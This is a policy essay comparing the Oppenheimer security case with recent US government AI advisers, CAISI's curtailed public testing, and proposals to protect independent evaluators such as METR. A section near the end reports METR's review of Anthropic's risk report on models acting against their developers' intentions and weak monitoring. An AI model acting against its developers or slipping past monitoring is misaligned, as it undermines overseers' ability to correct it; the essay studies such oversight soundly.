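Frank Kendall was Secretary of the Air Force under President Biden. In July 2026 the New York Times reported security concerns about the new Air Force One, a jet given to Trump by Qatar and refitted for $400 million. Kendall told the paper there would not have been enough time for "all the normal Air Force One modifications". On 7 August the Pentagon revoked his eligibility for classified information and barred him from any sensitive position (Bedayn and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon revokes former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's access to classified information*). The Pentagon alleged that he had disclosed sensitive information about the aircraft's capabilities to the media.

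Kendall denies disclosing anything classified. Three days later he said he would sue, and accused the administration of using clearances to retaliate against its critics. The Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026) reports that Trump had tried to suppress reports of problems with the jet, and that his Justice Department had subpoenaed the Times reporters, then withdrew the subpoenas under criticism from a judge.

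Unlike Hannah, Kendall knows what he is accused of, and if the accusation is true, the Pentagon had an ordinary reason to act. His quoted remark sounds like something an experienced official could say from general knowledge of how long such work takes. But it also points to a possible weakness in the President's aircraft, and outsiders cannot tell whether he said anything more. Experts who criticise secret programmes in public often have this problem, because well-informed criticism is easier to call a leak.

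A court could consider whether the Pentagon gave Kendall a proper chance to respond, at least if Ali's approach survives. Under *Egan* and *Lee*, the court would be very unlikely to decide whether he leaked anything. Kendall has hired Zaid to represent him.

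## What has happened to AI experts inside the US government?

Since 2025, the government has lost several senior experts on artificial intelligence (AI). Vinh Nguyen of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost his clearance and his job in August 2025. Collin Burns lasted about four days as head of the office that tests advanced AI models, and his successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. There is no public evidence that officials removed any of them for their advice about AI, though the cases resemble Oppenheimer's in other ways.

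### Vinh Nguyen

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, recruited Nguyen when he was seventeen. The Federation of American Scientists' short biography, *Vinh Nguyen*, describes him as the youngest employee the agency had ever promoted to its senior executive ranks. He became its first chief responsible AI officer and led its adoption of AI for intelligence and cybersecurity. Earlier, he had been the senior cyber analyst on the National Intelligence Council, which advises the Director of National Intelligence, and had overseen analysis of election security. He lost his clearance, apparently because of this earlier work.

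Earlier that August, the website RealClearInvestigations had published claims by a whistleblower, an analyst who had looked into a supposed secret server linking Trump Tower with Russia's Alfa Bank in 2016. The analyst found little or no evidence of collusion and said that his boss, reportedly Nguyen, then told him to stop investigating. Newsmax (2025) identifies this as the issue in Nguyen's case. Barnes and Haberman report that Sebastian Gorka, a national security official under Trump, drew attention to the article on social media.

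Even if the whistleblower's account is accurate, Nguyen may not have done anything wrong. A manager may reasonably stop work that is finding nothing, but he may also stop it to avoid recording a conclusion that would help a politician he dislikes. Someone would have had to look at the evidence and ask Nguyen for his side to know which reason applied.

According to Newsmax's summary of New York Times reporting, Lieutenant General William Hartman, the NSA's acting director, learned that Nguyen's name would be on Gabbard's list, pleaded for him and asked to see the evidence. Gabbard refused. Hartman took some risk by asking, since the administration had ousted his predecessor that spring.

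When General Groves kept Oppenheimer in 1943, he had seen the file and could overrule the security officers. Hartman had neither the file nor that power, and so could not weigh Nguyen's value against the risk, despite being the person best placed to do it. Zuckert held that officials must consider the job to be done as well as the person, and by that standard this was a poor way to decide.

Nguyen, like Oppenheimer, also lost his clearance after an unfriendly article. Strauss had a hand in the 1953 *Fortune* article about Oppenheimer, but there is no sign that Gabbard was involved in the one about Nguyen. The larger difference is that the accusation had nothing to do with Nguyen's AI work, so the government lost his advice on AI as a side effect of a dispute about 2016.

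How much it lost is uncertain. Former officials told Barnes and Haberman that Nguyen's departure could set back the development of key technologies, but these officials were colleagues who admired him, and outsiders cannot check their prediction. Nguyen is now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. In October 2026 he published priorities for a new White House task force on AI, covering industry self-regulation, the security of models that anyone can download, and talks with China, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). An AI expert without a clearance can still say much more from public information than a nuclear weapons adviser without one could in 1954, though Nguyen cannot see what the NSA has learned since he left.

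### Collin Burns

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

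Its job is to test what advanced models can do, especially for cyberattacks and for making biological or chemical weapons. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's official remit also covers foreign models and voluntary agreements with American developers. The office is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so it has to defend the companies whose products it tests.

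In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to run CAISI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a Washington Post report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A department official gave a milder account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), saying that the department had decided "to move in a different direction" while Burns was still being onboarded, had picked Fall instead, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

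Both accounts could be true, since the department may have chosen someone else because the White House objected. They differ mainly on whether Burns had started. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote that the administration ousted Burns four days into his tenure, and later press reports mostly agree. Mitchell added a note to her article saying that an earlier version had said Burns "would leave CAISI", which suggests he had started. The department did not explain why it changed its mind, so only the Post's account gives a reason.

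Anthropic was in serious trouble with the administration when Burns lost the job. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* recounts that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called it a "supply chain risk to national security". Even so, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model when Burns was removed.

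The hostility did not last. In June Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see it as a security threat, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had dropped Burns, told an interviewer, "We trust Anthropic," and explained that the company had done what the administration asked, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). If Burns lost his post because officials distrusted his former employer, they had given up that reason within five months.

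There was a reasonable case against appointing Burns, because the head of CAISI supervises tests of Anthropic's models, and someone who has just left the company may have friends there or own its shares. But governments usually handle such conflicts by requiring officials to sell the shares and stay out of certain decisions. The same objection would also have applied to OpenAI, where Burns had worked too. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on keeping models aligned with human intentions, was still CAISI's head of AI safety that July. Christiano did not run the office, so the comparison is imperfect, but having worked at an AI company evidently did not disqualify someone by itself.

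Burns's case most resembles the part of the Oppenheimer hearing that worried the Illinois physicists, guilt by association. Nobody publicly accused him of doing anything, and he had no time to give advice that anyone could dislike. He also suffered much less than Oppenheimer, because he lost an appointment but no official announced a finding about his character.

### Chris Fall

Fall looked like a safer choice. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and came from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary". In April, the department's spokesman had introduced him as the next director and praised his scientific leadership, but the department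 had not said the appointment was temporary.

The administration has not explained Fall's resignation. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026) referred to reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, and asked for the justification. Most news organisations have reported only that Fall resigned.

He left soon after a confused dispute over Anthropic's models, which invites speculation about why. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to get approval before any foreign national used its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions after about two weeks. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall held technical meetings with the company, but the results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

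*SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic that CAISI's researchers had tested both its old and its new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the experts' conclusion was awkward for their own department, which had just restricted the models. Of the three cases, this comes closest to unwelcome technical advice. But the description of the finding is Anthropic's, the department soon lifted the restrictions, and no report connects the episode with Fall's departure.

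### Has anyone lost a post over AI advice?

No case made public in 2025 or 2026 shows an official losing a post or a clearance because of advice about AI.

| | Oppenheimer, 1954 | Nguyen, 2025 | Burns, 2026 | Fall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What he lost | Clearance | Clearance and job | Directorship of CAISI | Directorship of CAISI, by resigning |
| Official reason | Character and associations | General misconduct alleged against 37 people | The department chose someone else | The post was always temporary |
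| Other explanation | Advice on the hydrogen bomb | Intelligence work from 2016 | Former job at Anthropic | None established |
| Unwelcome advice in his field | Yes | None reported | None, for lack of time | Possibly, with no reported link to his exit |

Chris Krebs, who contradicted Trump about the 2020 election, is a closer parallel to Oppenheimer than any of the AI experts. The government could have removed someone over AI advice without the public learning of it, since much of the advice is secret and an official can decline to renew a contract without giving a reason. But the AI experts' cases don't prove that the government punishes honest advice on AI.

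There is some evidence of caution. Two former officials discussed CAISI's troubles with the Associated Press in November 2026 only anonymously, to avoid "repercussions for current staffers", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two people are a very small sample, and they were worried about talking to the press, not about giving frank advice inside the government.

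### Fewer published tests

The government has done more to restrict what CAISI publishes than to punish its experts for their advice. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, part of its website describing agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would keep testing models internally.

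In that order, signed on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The objections came from both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, supported the NSA's role but asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. He pointed out that CAISI had publicized security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that American businesses could avoid them. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump had directed it to study them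 in his 2025 AI plan.

The pause was not complete. In July CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out a week after the Journal's report. By 8 November, however, ABC News was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. It is fair to say that the administration curtailed the public evaluations, but less accurate to say that it moved them to classified agencies, because the classified process covers cyber capabilities and CAISI still has the job of leading unclassified tests.

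There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on which model is best at breaking into networks could help an attacker choose one. But publishing test results also protects the people who run the tests. Other researchers can check and defend a public finding, and officials cannot easily misstate it. That check was missing in June, when Anthropic made a claim about its safeguards and the public had the company's summary of CAISI's opinion but no CAISI report to compare it with.

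### Who runs CAISI now

When Fall left, Arvind Raman became acting director. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been sworn in three weeks earlier as director of NIST, a much larger organisation that he still runs. The Commerce Department said in July that it expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but it had not done so by 8 November.

Control of CAISI seems to have been passing to the White House meanwhile. In October a White House official told The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, at about the time Burns left, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The White House attributed the move to problems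 coordinating with the Commerce Department.

Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's findings could now be altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the office more prominence and money, and it needs both. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer found that CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but that nobody in the government or the companies had to listen to it.

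Both sides have a point. The GAC also stayed close to the agency it advised, but it had its own chairman and its members served fixed terms. CAISI's acting director has another full-time job, and its staff now answer informally to people who helped stop its reports.

### When the experts work for companies

In Oppenheimer's day the government controlled nearly all knowledge of nuclear weapons, but today private companies build the most advanced AI models, and most of the people who understand these models in detail have worked for one of those companies. CAISI tests models before release because the developers allow it. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

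A government that wants expert advice on AI therefore often has to choose between former and current employees of AI companies. Officials may distrust former employees, as they apparently distrusted Burns. Current employees may know more about the latest models, but their employers gain or lose money depending on what the government decides.

These suspicions now extend to people who have never worked for an AI company. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a technology adviser to President Biden, hired staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The staff later supported policies that Anthropic also supported. In September, the same newspaper's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic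 were backing supposedly independent groups that warn about AI.

Readers should know who funds such groups. But a funder's interest does not make a warning false, and suspicion about funding can discourage honest advice, as in Morris's model. An honest adviser who thinks an AI system is dangerous may now have a reason to play down the danger, because a warning could make her sound like an ally of Anthropic even if she has never taken money from the company.

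People on the other side of the argument have interests too. In March Trump moved David Sacks, a Silicon Valley figure who had been his chief adviser on AI, to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he co-chairs with Kratsios. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, among the members. Zuckerberg does not need a government salary, so in that respect he is freer than most advisers. But Meta develops AI models, and any rules would affect it. He has also seen the Pentagon blacklist a competitor that refused its demands, which might make any chief executive hesitate to tell the President something unwelcome.

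### Who advises on the secret questions

The public knows roughly which officials handle classified AI questions but much less about whom they consult. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency run the new secret tests. In October, a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Four officials lead it, including Jay Clayton, who now holds Gabbard's old post as Director of National Intelligence. The Force has no legal authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory body.

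Trump has also asked the science council for a report on the risks of AI. The council is the successor to the committee that Killian chaired for Eisenhower, though its members now include heads of the companies whose products it will assess. The Pentagon has its own boards of outside scientists and executives, but little of their advice on AI is public.

Some of the most influential advice has come through informal channels. In the June dispute over Anthropic's models, Amazon took its safety concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Meanwhile, the White House was losing people who understood the technology. Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped its AI policy with Sacks, and Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, were both about to leave.

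In 1949 the GAC's advice was secret, but its members were known presidential appointees, and outsiders would have noticed if one had left the committee. No comparable list seems to exist of the outside experts who see classified evidence about AI. If officials stopped consulting one of them after an unwelcome answer, probably only the expert would notice.

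## Which arrangements would protect independent AI advisers?

The most useful protection is modest: officials who no longer want an adviser should end the appointment and leave the security clearance alone. An expert whom officials stop consulting loses much less than Oppenheimer did, because no agency has called her untrustworthy and others can still ask for her advice. This rule could have spared Oppenheimer most of his ordeal. If the AEC had held a full hearing anyway, his best chance would have been with judges Strauss had not chosen and a lawyer who was allowed to read the evidence. Fixed terms, dissents sent to Congress, a position outside government and a right to publish would have done little for him, although they could do more for AI experts.

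Few writers have drawn lessons for AI advisers from the case. Kai Bird, Oppenheimer's biographer, came close in a July 2023 New York Times essay, *The Tragedy of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He thought the hearing had warned generations of scientists to avoid public controversy, and he wanted politicians to listen more to people who build AI, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI. But new AI rules would apply to Altman's own company. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, argued in the same newspaper that month that engineers' qualms should not stop them from building AI weapons. Neither essay is about how to protect advisers, so rules for protecting them have to be inferred mostly from the record of 1954.

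### End the appointment, not the clearance

Under this rule, an agency that no longer wants someone's advice ends the contract or lets it run out, without making a finding about security. Other agencies can keep the expert cleared if they want to. An agency opens a clearance case only when it has evidence that the person may give away secrets.

Rabi recommended something like this to the Gray Board, and the board's majority thought it sensible. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of his brief, Garrison told the AEC that it was deciding whether Oppenheimer could be employed on any project that needed access to secrets, not just whether to keep employing him itself. If the contract had lapsed, he would have lost only a minor consultancy.

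A rule that allows clearance cases over threats to secrets would still have allowed one based on Borden's letter, which accused Oppenheimer of spying. But an inquiry into that charge alone would probably have been short. Garrison did not cross-examine Borden, because Gray had assured him that the board had no evidence of espionage.

The rule protects an adviser's reputation and her work for other agencies, but not her influence on the officials who dropped her, and it may encourage them to drop her sooner. Governments are entitled to choose their advisers, as the Los Alamos petitioners accepted, and a rule that stopped them would leave committees full of people whom officials ignored. Agencies could at least publish their outside advisers' names and departure dates, so that outsiders would notice if several left after an unwelcome report. Under the rule, the Commerce Department treated Collin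 Burns acceptably, however poor its reasons, because it made no finding against his character.

### Keep advice out of clearance cases

Vannevar Bush wanted the Gray Board to refuse any charge that could be read as an attack on Oppenheimer's opinions. A modern rule could likewise forbid agencies to cite an adviser's professional judgements in a charge, and require adjudicators to strike out any that appear. The American Physical Society's council argued against charges based on policy disagreement in June 1954, writing that they "appear to be customary in Russia".

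Security officers would lose very little if they couldn't treat an adviser's advice as evidence of disloyalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one adviser in a thousand is a Soviet spy, that a spy would oppose the hydrogen bomb nine times in ten, and that an honest adviser would oppose it half the time. Learning that someone opposed the bomb then raises the chance that he is a spy from 0.1% to 0.18%. Investigators who followed up every opponent would look into about 555 honest advisers for each spy. Officers should still be allowed to consider an adviser's advice when other evidence suggests that a foreign government is directing him, because the advice might then show what that government wanted.

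In 1954 the rule would have kept the hydrogen bomb paragraph out of Nichols's letter and eliminated one of the board majority's four grounds. It probably would not have changed the final vote, because the commissioners relied mainly on the Chevalier story. An official with a grudge against an adviser can obey the rule and cite an old fault instead.

A companion rule would have helped Oppenheimer more. It would let an agency that had cleared someone in full knowledge of a fault reopen the matter only with significant new evidence. When the AEC cleared Oppenheimer in 1947, it knew that he had lied to Pash. Without that lie, the majority would have had to rely on lesser items, such as the Seaborg letter and his later contact with Chevalier. Zuckert had voted on the combination of facts, so he might well have changed his vote, but Oppenheimer needed two commissioners to change theirs.

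Such a rule could tie a government to its mistakes, but it would still let officials act on new evidence. British officials repeatedly cleared Klaus Fuchs although they had a report that he was a Communist. Decoded Soviet messages exposed him in 1949, and the rule would have let officials use them because they were new. The agency would also have to show that it had known about the fault, so the rule would not protect an adviser who had hidden something.

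### Neutral judges and cleared lawyers

The Department of Energy already sends contested clearance cases to a judge outside its security staff. A stronger system would do this for every agency, make the judge's decision final and stop agency heads from bypassing the process. It would also need lawyers whose own clearances did not depend on the agency they were opposing, perhaps from a standing pool approved by a court.

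Two existing legal procedures offer models for handling secret evidence. In American criminal trials, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document, if the defendant can still make his case. Since 1997, Britain has used "special advocates" in some deportation cases. These security-cleared lawyers see the secret evidence and argue for the person, but generally cannot discuss it with him afterwards. The American model would have suited Oppenheimer better, because Garrison needed to show him the transcript of the Pash interview and ask what he had meant. A special advocate could not have done that.

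This protection had the best chance of changing the result of a full hearing. One more vote for Oppenheimer would have won him the board's recommendation, and a tribunal with the final say would have taken the decision away from Strauss. A fair tribunal might still have ruled against Oppenheimer, since Murray and Zuckert, whom Strauss did not choose, both found the record bad enough to deny him clearance.

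An adviser's protection depends heavily on the question that the judges have to answer. John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war, told the Gray Board that the country was secure only if it had "the best brains and the best reach of mind". A chapter of the Federation of American Scientists likewise wanted boards to weigh the advantages of keeping an outstanding person. This approach protects advisers only while officials need them, and Nichols could reply that the AEC no longer needed Oppenheimer. Smyth's narrower question, whether a person is likely to give away secrets, is safer for an adviser because the answer does not depend on her usefulness.

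These protections would cause more delay, require more people to know the secrets, and lead to some wrong decisions in favour of dangerous people. A person who has lied to investigators may be lying about something worse. Agencies could limit the risk by suspending access during the case, as long as the suspension had a deadline.

### Fixed terms and removal for cause

Congress can give an adviser a fixed term and let officials remove her only for a stated reason, such as neglect or misconduct. A term protects an adviser on secret matters only if her access lasts as long as her appointment. Oppenheimer served his full term on the GAC, throughout the dispute over the hydrogen bomb. The AEC suspended his clearance later, when he was a consultant on contract. A longer term would not have saved him, because the AEC could still have suspended his clearance and left him on a committee whose papers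 he could not read.

Renewable terms also give advisers a reason to please the officials who decide on reappointment. In 1951 Murray argued for dropping Fermi, which shows that officials did consider dissent when an adviser's term ended. A single long term with no reappointment would remove that reason, though an adviser might still want another government job afterward.

Fixed terms would sometimes leave governments with advisers who were wrong, as Oppenheimer's panel was about the Super. AI also changes quickly, so a six-year term may be too long for an expert whose knowledge comes from a company she has left. Three-year terms with staggered appointments seem a better compromise.

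The Supreme Court has also increasingly sided with Presidents who dismiss officials whom Congress tried to protect. A committee that only gives advice exercises none of the President's power, so Congress should find it easier to protect the committee's members than the director of CAISI, who runs a government programme.

### Dissents that reach Congress

The GAC's members attached signed statements to their 1949 report, and their arguments reached Truman. A rule could require an agency to send such statements to the congressional committees that oversee it, in classified form if necessary. Legislators would then learn that experts disagreed, even if officials preferred to withhold the objections.

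The State Department has had a weaker version since 1971. Diplomats can send objections to senior officials through its Dissent Channel, and the department's rules forbid reprisals. Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, endorsed one of the first such cables, in which his staff protested American silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what became Bangladesh. The Nixon administration removed him from the post within months.

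Oppenheimer could not have relied on Congress for protection. Borden came from the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. According to the Federation's newsletter, the committee's chairman in 1954, Sterling Cole, said he would not look into the case if the AEC ruled against Oppenheimer but might hold hearings if it cleared him. A commissioner who wanted to avoid hearings therefore had a reason to vote against Oppenheimer. Written dissents can also help a prosecutor, as the majority annex helped Robb.

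A legislature can be more useful when it wants facts that someone else is withholding. In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full text of an outside assessment of how far AI was speeding up its own research. The company had removed much of the evidence before publication. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in his reply of the same title, asked for the report in confidence by 11 December. He pointed out that the reason for not publishing the material did not justify keeping it from a committee that could read it privately.

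His argument applies even better to governments, which already show secret papers to some legislators. But legislators leak, and a President who expects every objection to reach his opponents may stop asking advisers questions. Limiting the rule to formal reports and keeping conversations private would reduce that danger.

### An outside base with several sponsors

JASON is the best-known American attempt to protect independent scientific advisers. Physicists founded the group in 1960, and its members are several dozen scientists who mostly work at universities. They hold security clearances, spend part of each summer studying technical problems for the government and choose their own successors. The nonprofit MITRE handles the contract.

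The arrangement has produced unwelcome advice. In 1966 and 1967 four JASON members studied the use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam and concluded that it would do the United States more harm than good. In 1995 a JASON panel found that the country could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions, a finding that helped President Clinton decide to seek a complete test ban. Protected experts can also be wrong. In 1966 JASON members proposed an electronic barrier to detect supplies moving into South Vietnam, and the Pentagon spent heavily on a version that did not stop the traffic.

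JASON's sponsors have tried to control the group or drop it. Ann Finkbeiner's history *The Jasons* (2006) describes how the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted to choose some of its members. JASON refused, DARPA ended its support in 2002, and another Pentagon office took over. On 28 March 2019 the Pentagon told MITRE that it was ending the JASON contract, with about a month's notice. The public learned of this when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing on 9 April. The Pentagon said its requirements had changed, and there is no public evidence that it was punishing the group for a particular study.

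JASON had several government customers by then, but they all ordered studies through the Pentagon's contract, so one office could threaten all of its work. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency offered a temporary contract. Congress then told the Pentagon, in the defence law for 2020, to seek a new contract with JASON and to notify Congress before ending it. Having several sponsors helped because one was willing to step in, but separate contracts would have been safer. Even separate contracts would not protect a group from a President who told every agency to stop using it.

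Oppenheimer had a job outside government in Princeton, but his access to classified information still depended on the AEC. An outside job would protect an adviser's access only if at least two agencies cleared her independently, which would duplicate some work.

METR, the nonprofit whose report Byrne wanted, has a similar position among AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of risks from AI agents that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic does not pay METR for its reviews. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their staff and is funded by individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

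Advisers can depend on a company for more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not, and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably bar METR from the work, and adds that it is short of staff and has only the authority Anthropic gives it. The last point seems the strongest, because a company can end access for any reason, whereas social ties are hard to avoid in a small field and METR discloses them. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

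Governments' own advisers can be close to companies as well. Matt Clifford, who had advised the British Prime Minister on AI, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether some conflicts are too large to manage by staying out of particular decisions. Protecting advisers from dismissal would make this problem worse unless it came with strict rules on shares, outside jobs and later employment.

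### A right to publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how the terms of access affect what an outside expert can say. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote a public report on the risks from its models and a fuller internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the part about models acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

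Readers could not have reached that last conclusion from the public report, and METR published it anyway. But Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The public could read the criticism only because Anthropic allowed it. A company could let many mild reviews through while expecting to use its veto later.

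Anthropic gave up the veto for later work. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team was getting access much like an employee's. A Ukrainian report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), quotes the terms. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data, legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, but may not reveal what was cut.

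METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of the new terms. The evaluators reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, however, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

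They also learned from comparing the public and private versions. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that the private report was less sure. It gave a central estimate of just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider who had seen only the public report would have struggled to challenge it.

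Keeping earlier drafts public also helps protect advisers. When Anthropic planned changes to its February report after a review, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one and explained the differences, so Anthropic could improve its report without erasing the criticism.

A government could adopt similar terms for cleared advisers. An adviser would have the right to publish her conclusion and to say that secret evidence supported it. The agency could remove material in listed categories but would have to disclose the removal, and someone outside the agency would settle disputes. If the GAC's members had been free to publish their reasons in 1949, *Fortune* would have found it harder to describe a hidden campaign. But publication would not have helped Oppenheimer with the Chevalier story, and might have made him enemies sooner.

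Publishing a conclusion can be dangerous even without the supporting details. If a report named one AI model as unusually good at designing a pathogen, criminals would know which model to steal. For such findings, a confidential report to legislators is safer than publication. Most findings are less sensitive, and Senator Budd was right to want CAISI to keep publishing those.

### What the AI laws and bills would reach

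Lawmakers have mostly tried to protect people who work for AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. The protected employees are those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. These protections do not cover federal advisers, and a state cannot decide who gets a federal security clearance.

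The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees of AI companies nationwide, some of whom have signed agreements that discourage them from talking to the government, according to *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a release from Senator Grassley's office. His office later reported that 22 groups had written in support. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but it has been in committee since 15 May 2025, and wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, lists no further action. Unless it passes by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, its supporters will have to start again. Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would protect whistleblowers and require outside audits of the leading developers, but it would also override some state laws, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues' *US Federal*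 (2026).

The SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, comes closest to creating advisers who would need protection. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Whom it mainly concerns | Would it protect a cleared government adviser? |
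|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees of developers who work on serious risks | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In a Senate committee | Current and former employees of AI companies | No, unless she had worked for a company and was reporting on it |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Only from the company |

Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would have a large advantage over METR, because a company could not end their access when it disliked their findings. But they would work for the government, and the officials above them could end their access for the same reason. Officials have already stopped the public reports of CAISI's staff.

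A case from banking is a warning for evaluators who work inside companies. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that this was why it dismissed her. A judge threw out her case in 2014, partly because she had accused Goldman of falling short of official guidance, not of breaking a law or regulation. AI evaluators will often be in her position, since they mostly judge how dangerous something is and seldom catch anyone breaking the law.

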